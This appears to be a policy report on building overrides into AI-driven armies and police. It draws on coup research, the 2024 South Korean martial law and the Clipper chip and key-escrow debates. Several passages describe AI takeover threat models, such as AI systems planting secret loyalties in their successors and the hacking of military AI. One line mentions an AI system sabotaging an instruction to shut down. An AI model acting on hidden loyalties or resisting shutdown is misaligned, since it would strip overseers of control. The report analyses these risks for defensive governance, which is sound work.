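# Built-in overrides for automated armies and police, and the lessons of the encryption back-door debate

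## What an override is and why automated forces raise the question

An override is a mechanism that designers build into a machine so that someone outside the ordinary chain of command can stop it, block its orders or redirect it. Overrides matter most for an automated force, meaning an army or police unit whose machines carry out orders without a human who could refuse at the point of action. A court or legislature with an override could check whoever commands the machines. In this report, the holder is the body that has the key to the override, and the restrained party is the one whose use of force it checks, usually the executive.

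Cryptographers have objected to a similar arrangement since the 1990s. Governments wanted a built-in way to read encrypted messages, which cryptographers call exceptional access, and the cryptographers argued that nobody could restrict it to its legitimate holder. Their argument was about reading messages, whereas an override stops or directs force, so it is not obvious how much of the argument applies to overrides.

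### Soldiers who might refuse

Until now, a ruler who wanted to use force against a parliament has had to get other people to do it. The plotters who tried to seize power in Moscow in 1991 called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain their troops would not obey, according to a War on the Rocks article on Naunihal Singh's study of coups. Singh argues that ideology matters little in a military coup and that soldiers do not necessarily join the side they agree with. But the plotter has the same problem whether troops refuse out of conscience or calculation.

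A more recent case is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. About 1,900 police officers closed off the National Assembly, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in, according to the constitutional-law blog I-CONnect. Around midnight more than 200 soldiers arrived by helicopter. They broke second-floor windows and entered at about 12:45 a.m., while staff barricaded the doors and sprayed them with fire extinguishers. At 1:01 a.m., with 190 of its 300 members present, the Assembly voted to lift martial law.

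Yoon had ordered the military to remove the lawmakers by force before they could vote, and the Constitutional Court later found the order unconstitutional (The Korea Times, 2025). The soldiers were in the building for about 15 minutes before the vote but did not carry out the order. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* describes troops hesitating before citizens who blocked them with bare hands. Several commanders also refused orders, which "probably prevented a greater catastrophe", according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

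Under Article 77 of South Korea's constitution, the president can declare martial law but must lift it when a majority of the National Assembly asks, as IACL-AIDC Blog's *2024 Martial Law in South Korea* (2024) explains. But in 1952 a president ignored such a resolution, according to I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. In 2024 martial law ended about six hours after it began because the soldiers let the Assembly vote and people obeyed the result.

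Some of the restraint that night may have come from above. In February 2026 a trial court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection, and both sides appealed. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the court counted in his favour efforts to limit live ammunition and direct physical force, along with his clean record, his many years in public office and the plan's lack of sophistication. South Korea's defence ministry still seems to think refusal matters. By June 2026 it was reviewing ways to let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them, according to Hwang (2026), in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* Such a rule would have no effect if machines replaced the soldiers.

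### The Forethought argument

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this worry into a full argument. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power around. Replacing the soldiers with machines controlled by one person would end that dependence. A plotter would not need to control the whole army, because a small force is enough if the others stay out. The paper cites coups carried out by 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981.

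They describe four routes to a coup through military AI. One is a flawed command structure, in which the machines openly obey a single person. They imagine robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first, so that when the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out an illegal order. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a respectable reason to ask for obedience, and a war scare can cut short any debate about granting it.

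Secret loyalties are harder to spot. Machines with a secret loyalty appear to serve the state but actually serve someone else, most likely an executive at the company whose AI helped design them. That executive could have each generation of AI systems plant the loyalty in the next, until it reached the systems the army buys. Testing those systems at the time of purchase might then be too late.

The remaining routes are hacking, where someone with far better cyber tools than everyone else breaks into machines already in service, and a private build-up, where someone uses AI to design and manufacture their own force quickly and in secret. An override on the state's machines would not stop a private force, because its builder would leave the override out.

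Weapons with autonomous functions are decades old. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system, the Patriot air-defence system and Harpy-type loitering munitions. All of these can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions, but none could carry out a task like clearing a parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say their scenarios need AI far beyond what existed in 2025, and they expect military rivalry to push such systems into service before the safeguards are ready. Their argument depends heavily on that forecast. An army that kept humans for all domestic duty would avoid much of the problem. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar tentatively suggest a rule of that sort, under which fully autonomous weapons could act at home only against foreign invaders or other AI systems.

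Their main proposal against one-person command is that orders should either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking officials, "with possible judicial vetoes". An appendix describes two arrangements. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general would have to go through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of machines could act together but take orders only after several people had approved them, with more approvals needed for bigger changes of aim, and a court might veto unlawful orders. As a defence against secret loyalties, the appendix also proposes a remote off-switch in human hands, hard-coded so that it does not depend on what a neural network has learned.

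That is more or less the whole specification. It leaves open which court would have the veto, how a machine would recognise a genuine ruling, what it would do while waiting for one, and who could remove the off-switch. The authors call these recommendations preliminary and admit to significant uncertainty about which rules would work best. The later Forethought post is no more specific, mentioning "multi-party authorization schemes" only in a parenthesis, as something for more people to think through. It also concedes that some such rules may slow the adoption of AI, which would be a real disadvantage for a democracy with foreign rivals.

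The report contains a case for an override, but its account of hacking also shows why one could be dangerous. A single AI project may design most of a country's military machines and reuse the same software across them, so a few flaws would leave most of the machines open to attack. In the report's example, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking tools disables some of the machines and uses the rest to impose martial law. An off-switch in every machine would also be a shared component, and it could be operated remotely. Anyone who learned to use it without authorization could switch off the whole force at once.

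Its authors also see a danger in the holder. If machines everywhere deferred fully to a committee that interpreted their rules, they write, the committee could stage a coup. Courts do not have that kind of power now, because an army would be unlikely to back a supreme court that baselessly claimed the right to govern. Human refusal checks judges as well as presidents, and an automated force would remove both checks. (One alternative is to train the machines themselves to refuse unlawful orders, though *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) leaves it an open question whether military AI can permit disobedience of the human kind.)

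### Four kinds of override

Overrides differ in what they let the holder do, and in what happens when the holder does nothing.

- A stop command halts machines that would otherwise keep running. Example: a constitutional court sends out an order and every police drone over the capital lands.
- An approval requirement leaves certain orders without effect until the holder has signed them. Example: armed robots will not enter the parliament building unless the Speaker has signed the order.
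- A renewal requirement makes machines stop working after a set time unless the holder renews their permission. Example: an army's robots run for 90 days and then shut down if the legislature has not voted an extension.
- Takeover access lets the holder give the machines new orders. Example: an officer of the court directs the robots outside parliament back to their barracks.

Constitutions already contain versions of the milder kinds of override, which rely on people to obey them. Article 77 of South Korea's constitution is a stop command. In 2025 the Assembly added a rule close to an approval requirement, which bars soldiers and police from interfering in parliament without the Speaker's prior approval, according to Arise News' *South Korea Revises Martial Law Rules After Yoon’s Controversial Decree*. The US Constitution has a renewal requirement, since Congress may not fund the army for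 more than two years at a time.

If somebody jams the radio link, a stop command never arrives and the machines carry on. Machines under an approval or renewal requirement instead do less and less the longer the link is jammed, which is good for the parliament but could be disastrous in a war.

The effect of stealing the holder's key also depends on the type of override. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that a cyber-attack on an automated military could give the attacker control of it, whereas other kinds of attack would only disable it. Stolen takeover access would give the thief that control. A stolen stop command would only disable the force, but that can be enough for a plotter who has a small force of his own and mostly needs the others to stay out of the way. A stolen approval key moves no machine by itself, because someone in command still has to issue the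 order, but a commander who steals it can approve his own orders.

### Secret and declared overrides, and two near neighbours

Any of these mechanisms can be secret or declared. The hidden loyalties in the Forethought scenarios amount to secret takeover access. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require a declared override for a different purpose. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from running AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut the systems down. After certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. The bill's sponsors present it as protection against systems that can cause catastrophic harm (Office of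 Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

An opinion piece in CyberScoop calls the same switches a back door. A back door is a way into a system, built in on purpose, that bypasses its normal protection. It may be secret or declared. The label fits takeover access well and a remote stop command tolerably, but it fits an approval requirement poorly, because that adds a protection instead of bypassing one. Declaring an override shows attackers what to look for, while keeping it secret prevents courts and voters from finding out who has it.

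An accidental flaw can look like an override from the outside. A programming mistake that lets a stranger ground a drone has the same effect as a stop command, but the maker will repair it once someone reports it. An override has to stay in the machine to serve its purpose, which gives attackers years to study it, and it can contain accidental flaws of its own.

A commander's own off switch is a different kind of safeguard. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a standard definition of "human-on-the-loop" weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force while a human operator oversees them and can override them. That operator is inside the chain of command. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* calls for the US government to keep authority over military software, including the power to stop a system or return it to an earlier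 version. That authority is also inside the chain of command. According to Responsible Statecraft, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment". All three safeguards are meant for machines that go wrong, and none helps when the machines work perfectly but the person with the switch has given an unlawful order.

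### Four tests

An override meant to restrain a government has to pass four tests.

- It works when needed: the signal reaches the machines, in time, and they respond.
- It works only for the holder, and not for a thief, a foreign state or a rogue employee.
- The restrained party cannot remove it, disable it or quietly buy machines without it.
- The holder is independent of the restrained party.

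The tests conflict. A switch that a single judge can reach in two minutes at night is likely to work when needed, but it is also easier to steal or extort. Dividing the key among several bodies, so that a minimum number must act together (a threshold scheme), makes the switch harder to steal but slower to use.

The South Korean Assembly's 1952 resolution passed the test of independence, since the Assembly was a separate branch of government, but it failed because the president could ignore it. The main appeal of an override is that it seems to solve this problem, since robots with a built-in mechanism would halt whether or not the president accepted the vote. This advantage lasts only as long as the president cannot have the mechanism removed.

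The *AI Kill Switch Act* would not provide an independent override if it were applied to a government, because a cabinet secretary holds the switch. A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the same secretary to reconsider, and the order stands in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but only after the secretary has issued it. This may be a sensible way to restrain an AI company, because the secretary is outside the company. The same design applied to an army would give the executive a switch over its own machines, which it already has.

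### Keys, signatures and updates

Cryptography addresses whether a machine can distinguish an override's rightful holder from an impostor, and readers need only a few basic ideas to follow the discussion.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a long number. One with 128 binary digits has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and no computer can try them all. Attackers therefore look for an easier way in, such as a copy of the key, a person who guards it, or a mistake in the software around it.

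In older forms of encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so the sender and receiver must both have it and keep it secret. Public-key cryptography uses a linked pair of keys. The owner shares the public key freely and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The mathematics linking the two keys makes it practically impossible to work out the private key from the public one.

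A digital signature uses such a pair to prove where a message came from. The owner feeds the message m and her private key into a procedure that produces a number s, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a check on m and s. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced s for exactly that message, so changing a single character of m makes it fail. Signing a message does not hide its contents. A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key, but not that the rightful owner used it, or used it freely.

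Overrides rely more on digital signatures than on secrecy. For a stop command, each machine would store the court's public key, and the court would sign an order for particular units to halt. An enemy who captured a robot and took it apart would find only the public key, which can't be used to forge an order. The order also needs a date or serial number, so that no one can record an old stop command and replay it during a battle. For an approval requirement, the machine would check two signatures, the commander's and the override holder's. A renewal requirement would use a signed permit with an expiry date, so it needs a clock that the restrained party cannot set back.

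Makers send software updates to machines already in use to repair faults or add functions. An update can change almost anything a machine does, so a well-designed machine installs only updates that carry the maker's signature. An update can replace the court's public key with a different one, or delete the instruction to check for the court's signature. If the executive controls the key that signs updates, it can remotely remove the override from every robot overnight. A manufacturer that controls the key has takeover access, even if the law calls it something else.

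## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the police a way to listen. The scheme was the first full attempt to build in access that only legitimate holders could use. It relied on key escrow, in which third parties keep copies of decryption keys and release them on lawful demand. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented it as a voluntary programme to make phone calls more private "while meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement".

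The government was reacting to the TSD-3600, which AT&T had announced in 1992. This small box plugged into an ordinary phone and encrypted calls with DES, the existing federal cipher. Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would use it. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative, and AT&T agreed to switch to the government's chip in return for a government promise to buy many of the new boxes. FBI director William Sessions put the price of 9,000 boxes at about $9 million in *Clipper Encryption* (1993), a briefing for the White House, and suggested paying with forfeited assets.

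### Three keys and an access field

A Clipper call involved three keys, each 80 binary digits long.

- The session key encrypted the conversation. The two phones agreed on a new one for every call.
- The chip key was unique to one chip and stayed in it for life. The government kept a copy in two parts.
- The family key was the same in every chip, and the police had it too.

The cipher itself, Skipjack, was an NSA design, and the government kept it classified. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, explain that anyone who knew how it worked could have built a device with the strong cipher and no escrow. (Both were close to the project. Dorothy Denning reviewed the classified design as an outside expert, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme.)

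Along with each call, the chip sent a block of 128 digits, officially the Law Enforcement Access Field. It had three parts:

- 32 digits that identified the chip
- 80 digits that contained the session key, encrypted with the chip key
- 16 digits of checksum, a short number calculated from the other contents and the details of the call, so that tampering would show

The chip then encrypted the whole field with the family key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a field with a correct checksum. The designers used this check to tie the encryption to the access, because a user who left out the field could not talk to a normal Clipper phone.

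### Splitting the chip key

The government split each chip key between two agencies. A computer produced two numbers, A and B, each 80 binary digits long, such that the chip key K = A ⊕ B. The symbol ⊕ means writing 0 where the digits of the two numbers match and 1 where they differ. If A is 0110 and B is 1101, for example, K is 1011. Someone who has only B learns nothing about K, since every possible K corresponds to some A. This is the simplest form of threshold scheme, with two holders who must both take part. If the key had instead been cut into two 40-digit pieces, an agency with one piece would have had only 2^40 possibilities left to try, about a trillion.

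The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the two agencies as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. The Justice Department said it had chosen them because they could protect sensitive information and respond quickly.

To listen to a call, investigators would record it along with its access field, then decrypt the field with the family key to get the chip's number. Each agency would supply its half of that chip's key, and a special machine would combine the halves, recover the session key and decrypt the conversation. Both phones used the same session key, so one chip key was enough to hear both sides. Denning and Smid give a target of two hours for the finished system, counted from when both agencies had the paperwork.

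That paperwork did not have to include the warrant. Sessions had told the White House that the agencies would release their halves only when served with a court order or other legal authority. The Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) instead required the investigating agency to certify that it had legal authority and to give a docket number or similar reference. A government attorney had to confirm this in writing, but only "as soon thereafter as practicable", so in federal criminal cases the agencies could release the halves before receiving the confirmation. A defendant could not have evidence thrown out because officials had broken the procedures. A judge still had to approve an ordinary wiretap, but no judge held a share of the key, and the two agencies relied on the investigators' account of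 what the judge had approved.

The split was also weaker in practice than the formula suggests. The whole key existed in one workstation when technicians programmed the chip, and again in the police machine during a wiretap. NIST acknowledged in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that two-party control had not been among the chip's original design criteria and depended on administrative rules. A commenter pointed out that anyone who obtained a chip key could decrypt everything that device had ever sent or would send. NIST replied that later designs could include a technical safeguard. In the meantime, an investigator was supposed to erase the key when the wiretap ended.

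### The case for escrow and the objections

Officials thought they had three choices, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). They could do nothing and gradually lose the ability to wiretap, promote weak encryption and leave businesses and citizens exposed, or offer strong encryption with escrow. They feared that "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals", as the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) put it, would use the same products as everyone else.

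The chip also had a respectable privacy argument in its favor. Hardly anyone encrypted phone calls in 1993, and an eavesdropper could tap a line with a pair of clips in the basement of an apartment building. The National Research Council observed that wide use of escrowed encryption would have improved confidentiality compared with that baseline. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, which allowed about 16 million times as many possible keys. Clipper was worse for privacy only in comparison with strong encryption without escrow, which is what its critics wanted.

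NIST received comments from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry and individual comments were hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the numbers partly reflect a campaign. But the objections were serious. The cipher was secret, so outsiders could not examine it. Many people also feared that a voluntary standard would lead to a ban on everything else. NIST answered that the administration had said it would not propose new legislation to limit encryption. However, according to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, documents released later show that the FBI believed encryption of this type would have to be compulsory.

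Some commenters also asked why a criminal would choose a phone that the government had said it could tap. NIST replied that the administration wanted to make strong encryption widely available and affordable, which didn't really address the question. The National Research Council reports a better answer. Officials hoped that a good escrowed product would shrink the market for unescrowed ones, which required Clipper to become the product people normally bought.

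The most important objection for overrides was that the two agencies that would hold the keys belonged to the executive, as did the police and intelligence services that would ask for them. Some commenters said that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. NIST called this a policy issue separate from the technical standard, and said the standard's technical benefits did not depend on who held the keys. That is true of protection against a foreign spy or a business rival, but not of protection against the government itself, because a president who wanted improper access could put pressure on both departments. The FBI briefing had recommended "disinterested" custodians from outside law enforcement, but such custodians could still be part of the executive. By 1996 the National Research Council was listing the judiciary and private companies among the possible holders.

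### A 16-digit check

Blaze was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the scheme came out. The NSA lent him a prototype of a related product, a plug-in computer card that used the same escrow system, and agreed that he could publish what he found. Most of the critics' questions were either political, such as why anyone should trust the government with the keys, or impossible to answer without classified information. Blaze instead used the card to test whether a user could have the encryption without giving the government access.

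Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that a user could get the receiving chip to accept a fake access field. The chip did not have the sender's chip key, so it could not tell whether the 80 binary digits in the middle of the field really contained the session key. It could check only the 16-digit checksum. There are 2^16 = 65,536 possible checksums, so a field of random digits had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and a user would need 65,536 attempts on average. Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's equipment, for an average total of about 42 minutes. Using 60 cards at once would reduce that to less than 45 seconds.

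The result would be an encrypted message that looked ordinary but had a useless access field. Investigators would discover the problem only when they tried to decrypt the message and found a valid checksum next to a meaningless chip number. They would then have no key to request.

A longer checksum would have stopped this attack. At the same speed, a 32-digit checksum would take one card about five years, and a 64-digit one about 22 billion years. But the 32-digit chip number and 80-digit session key already took up 112 of the field's 128 digits, leaving only 16 for the checksum. Blaze pointed out that a bigger field would probably mean re-engineering many of the existing parts, while a longer checksum in the same space would have to take digits from the chip number or the session key. Ken Shirriff had already raised the weakness in an internet newsgroup on 27 January 1994, about a week before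 the government adopted the standard.

The government's defenders replied, fairly, that callers would not wait 42 minutes for a call to connect. Denning and Smid noted that the AT&T phone device gave users no means of testing fields and timed out quickly. They expected production versions of the computer card to count bad fields and pause or lock up after too many. NIST (1994) insisted that the "basic design objective" had been met. Blaze agreed that the technique was impractical for live calls, perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence, but it did threaten email, fax and stored files. He was less impressed by a lockout, since an enemy could disable someone's card by feeding it noise. A lockout on an override would have a similar drawback. If a robot stopped accepting court orders after too many false ones, a plotter could block the real order by sending false ones first.

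Blaze's technique let the person under surveillance quietly switch it off. It did not let anyone read another person's messages, so Clipper provides little evidence about whether two agencies can keep a key safe. When Denning and Smid published their account in September 1994, the agencies had not yet released any key components for actual use.

### The device was in the user's hands

Better engineers, or the same ones with more room, could have avoided the short checksum. The deeper problem was that the chip belonged to the people it was meant to expose, who could experiment with it for as long as they liked. Blaze observed that the wiretapper took no active part in the communication and could do little to protect its interests once the devices were in use. The designers therefore had to anticipate every trick in advance. Blaze doubted that anyone could build such a system that resisted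 all of them and was still generally useful.

NIST estimated that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to defeat the chip's protective casing. That might be enough protection against a drug dealer, but an army that wanted to remove an override would have its own laboratories, a much larger budget and thousands of copies of the machine to take apart.

A digital signature would solve the checksum problem for an override, because no practical amount of guessing would produce a court's signature. But the executive would still possess the robots. Under an approval requirement, its technicians could remove the check for the court's signature instead of forging one. With a stop command, they could disconnect the receiver, and the robot would appear normal until the court tried to stop it. The override's designers would have one advantage over Clipper's,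 because a legislature can send inspectors to an army's depots, whereas nobody was going to inspect every private telephone. But the inspections would have to be frequent and the inspectors independent of the army.

### Few buyers

By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its encryption boxes, including models without the Clipper chip, according to the National Research Council. The 9,000 that the FBI planned to buy would account for most of these. NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Spread over 15,000 boxes, the running costs alone come to more than $1,000 a box each year, about what the government paid for the box itself. No other company brought out a full product based on the system.

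The government did find a use for the technology in its own offices. The NSA sought 750,000 of the computer cards, with the same escrow arrangement, mainly for a Defense Department messaging network. Staff there had to use the equipment their employer chose, while members of the public could choose for themselves and few bought a phone with a back door. An executive buying an automated force is in a position closer to the public's, because the override would restrain the executive itself. It would have little reason to order one unless the legislature made it a condition of funding.

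The administration began to retreat in July 1994. Vice President Al Gore offered to explore key escrow in software, with published ciphers and key holders outside government, but only for computer and video networks. Clipper would stay for telephones. That September the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported that the Clipper standard had not caught on within government and was largely unpopular outside it. In 1995 officials offered easier export licences for software whose keys were "properly escrowed". Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, describes the chip as defunct by 1996.

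Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that escrow would probably have failed anyway. The growing collection of keys would have been a tempting target, and Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt for almost nothing. Later versions of escrow also failed, and by the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules that were its main leverage over manufacturers. The chip maker Nvidia has since cited Clipper as a warning against putting switches in its own products. NIST formally withdrew the Clipper standard, *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), as obsolete in October 2015.

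## The cryptographers' argument against exceptional access

By the mid-1990s the American government had moved on from the Clipper chip to a broader demand. It would let companies sell strong encryption widely, including abroad, if somebody kept a way for the police to recover the keys. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined what any such scheme would need, whoever designed it. Its eleven authors included Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper. All eleven, with four newcomers, repeated the analysis for smartphones and messaging apps in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015).

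The argument starts from governments' requirements, which in 1997 were access without the user's knowledge, worldwide adoption, keys within two hours at any time of day, and coverage of live communications as well as stored files. Abelson and colleagues argued that these requirements caused difficulties "regardless of the design". A scheme that drops one requirement can therefore escape part of the argument, and the best replies have all done this.

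By 2015 the requirements were vaguer. FBI director James Comey said he wanted a "front door", and the British prime minister, David Cameron, said there should be no means of communication that the government could not read with a warrant. Abelson and colleagues complained that they had no specification to analyse. They also doubted the need for access, because in 1992 an FBI unit had wrongly warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible. That is a fair criticism of the FBI's forecasting, but it is weaker evidence about the need today, because popular messaging apps now encrypt everything by default.

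### Keys that somebody must keep within reach

A spare key helps the police only if somebody can retrieve it. For each request, Abelson and colleagues wrote in 1997, the staff of a key-recovery centre would have to identify the officer, check the court order, match it to the right user and data, check the dates, recover the key, format the result as required, send it only to the right people and keep a record. If they had two hours to respond, they would have an average of 15 minutes for each of these eight tasks. The United States alone had more than 17,000 police agencies that might make requests, and a clerk who had doubts about a request might not have time to resolve them.

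Identifying the officer is difficult. Criminals can forge paper documents, so officers would have to sign their requests cryptographically. But a thief who stole one officer's signing key could then use it to request everybody else's keys.

"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) accepted that splitting the key, as Clipper did, reduces the risk, but said it would at least double the cost of the agencies holding the parts. Attackers could still target the reassembled key or the system that quickly reassembled it. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) went further, saying that the demand for fast access made it impractical to split keys or keep them offline, as engineers normally do to protect something so valuable.

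Some of this argument applies to any design, because if access is possible, somebody can use a secret to get it. But any estimate of how often such secrets leak is a judgement about organisations, and the two-hour deadline was a policy choice.

Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, tried to show that a company could guard such a secret well enough. His proposal, called Clear, became widely known through a *Wired* article in April 2018. It covers only locked phones, and works like this:

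1. The manufacturer creates a pair of keys. It puts the public key in its phones and locks the private key in a vault.
2. Each phone encrypts its own passcode with the public key and stores the result.
3. Police who have seized a phone and obtained a warrant switch it to a special mode, in which it displays the encrypted passcode.
4. They send this to the manufacturer, whose staff check the warrant, decrypt the passcode inside the vault and send it back.
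5. When the police open the phone this way, a chip freezes its contents for good. Officers cannot tamper with the evidence, and the owner can see that somebody has been in.

Ozzie pointed out that phone makers already guard keys of similar value, such as the ones that sign their software updates, and that people accept the risk that those keys will be stolen.

Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer who co-wrote the 2015 paper "Keys Under Doormats," was among those who answered Ray Ozzie's argument for Clear. A company uses its update key on its own schedule, with a few trusted staff, but it would have to use the Clear vault every day to serve police forces everywhere. The FBI first said it had failed to get into 7,775 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted. *The Washington Post* put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. Even 2,000 a year is only five or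 six phones a day, though that is for one agency in one country.

Keys in constant use do get stolen. In 2023, hackers that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into email accounts at about two dozen organisations, including the State Department. Ozzie's side could cite the same case, since nobody concluded from it that companies should give up signing keys. His comparison shows that people tolerate some very dangerous keys when they get enough in return. Cryptography cannot settle whether police access is worth creating another.

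### Forward secrecy

Modern messaging systems are designed so that a key stolen today will not decrypt yesterday's messages, a property called forward secrecy. Usually, two devices agree on a fresh key for each conversation and then destroy it.

Two people, Alice and Bob, can agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. In a toy example, they publicly choose the numbers 23 and 5. Alice picks a secret number, 6, and sends Bob the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23, which is 8. Bob picks 15 as his secret number and sends Alice the remainder when 5^15 is divided by 23, which is 19. Alice then divides 19^6 by 23, and Bob divides 8^15 by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their session key. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but neither secret number. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, ordinary computers have no practical way to work out the secret numbers from the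 public ones.

Both devices erase their secrets and the session key after the conversation. They use their long-term keys only to sign the numbers they exchange, so that each can verify the other's identity. A spy who records everything and steals the long-term keys a year later still cannot read the old conversation.

Escrow undoes forward secrecy, which protects past messages if a key is later stolen. In the common design that Abelson and colleagues analysed in 2015, the sender's device encrypts the session key a second time, with the escrow agency's public key, and attaches the result to the message. Anyone who has the agency's private key, including a thief, can then open every message ever sent this way. The agency could switch to a new key every month and destroy each one after a year, but a thief would still get up to a year of everyone's messages. Abelson and colleagues likewise point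 out that if the police want to look back one year, one year of data is at risk.

The cryptographers wrote cautiously that "all known methods" of escrow conflict with forward secrecy. For old messages, the conflict is almost a matter of definition, so new methods won't remove it either. If an outsider can open an old message without help from either user, then something that can open it still exists, and a thief might take it.

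But the premise has little bearing on a locked phone, because the phone stores its owner's old data anyway, and it does not rule out a wiretap that starts only after a judge has signed a warrant. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, described such a wiretap in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018). They set out six principles, including that governments should not expect to get access every time, should not have unfettered access to users' data, and should not change the trust between a company and its users. They then observed that a messaging company could quietly add the police to a suspect's group chat as an extra participant. The encryption would not change, there would be no escrow key to steal, and the police would still be unable to read earlier messages.

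Critics called this the ghost proposal. In 2019 Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp were among those that signed an open letter against it. Their main objection was that the company running the app would have to deceive its users. Messaging apps tell users when somebody joins a conversation, and many let users compare codes to check that they are talking to the right person. The company would have to build a way to suppress both, and a hacker or a dishonest employee could use it too. The proposal would also be hard to reconcile with Levy and Robinson's own principle about trust. It has since become harder to carry out, because in 2023 WhatsApp and Apple introduced automatic checks meant to expose a secretly added key.

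Levy and Robinson answered differently, arguing that if the police cannot get access from companies, they will hack suspects' devices, which requires flaws that nobody has repaired. As Martin (2026) recounts in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, they warned that this conflicts with demands for governments to disclose every vulnerability they find. The point is good, and awkward for the cryptographers, because Blaze, Steven Bellovin and Susan Landau, who all co-wrote the 2015 report, had recommended such hacking as the safer course. The cryptographers reply that these flaws already exist, while an access mandate would create new ones on every device.

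### Flaws hide in complicated systems

An access system adds new software, new organisations and new procedures, and each can interact badly with the others. The cryptographers have good grounds for saying that even simple security software is hard to get right. Abelson and colleagues cite a well-known protocol for proving identity, published in 1978. A researcher found a flaw in it 17 years later. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 came from a single missing check. It remained for two years in software that about two-thirds of websites used, and left 17% of all sites open to data theft.

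The cryptographers' strongest example comes from the earlier fight over encryption. In the 1990s, American export rules forced companies to weaken the encryption in products for foreign customers. After the rules ended, many websites kept supporting the weak encryption to avoid losing visitors with old software. Researchers were still finding ways to exploit it in 2015.

Faults in police access would be harder to detect than faults in most features, because officers would normally use it in secret. Users report a failed video call or a payment that goes to the wrong account, but nobody outside would notice if a secret access path opened for the wrong person. Outsiders have exploited wiretapping functions in telephone networks in Greece and the United States.

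Still, this premise is an engineering judgement about how much complexity is too much. Every new feature adds some, and companies add features all the time. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) assumed that hundreds of thousands of developers would build and test access mechanisms. A narrower law could apply only to phones, where Apple and Google control the software on nearly every device. Clear, a proposal for phones, was simple enough to describe in five steps.

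Soon after the *Wired* article, the cryptographer Eran Tromer described a flaw in the five-step scheme that would let a spy trick the police into revealing the passcode to someone else's phone. The spy gets hold of the victim's phone for a while, puts it into the special mode and copies the encrypted passcode. He then builds a fake phone that displays the same encrypted passcode, and arranges for the police to seize it in a criminal investigation. The police have a genuine warrant, so the manufacturer decrypts the passcode. When an officer types it into the fake phone, the phone transmits it to the spy, who unlocks the real one.

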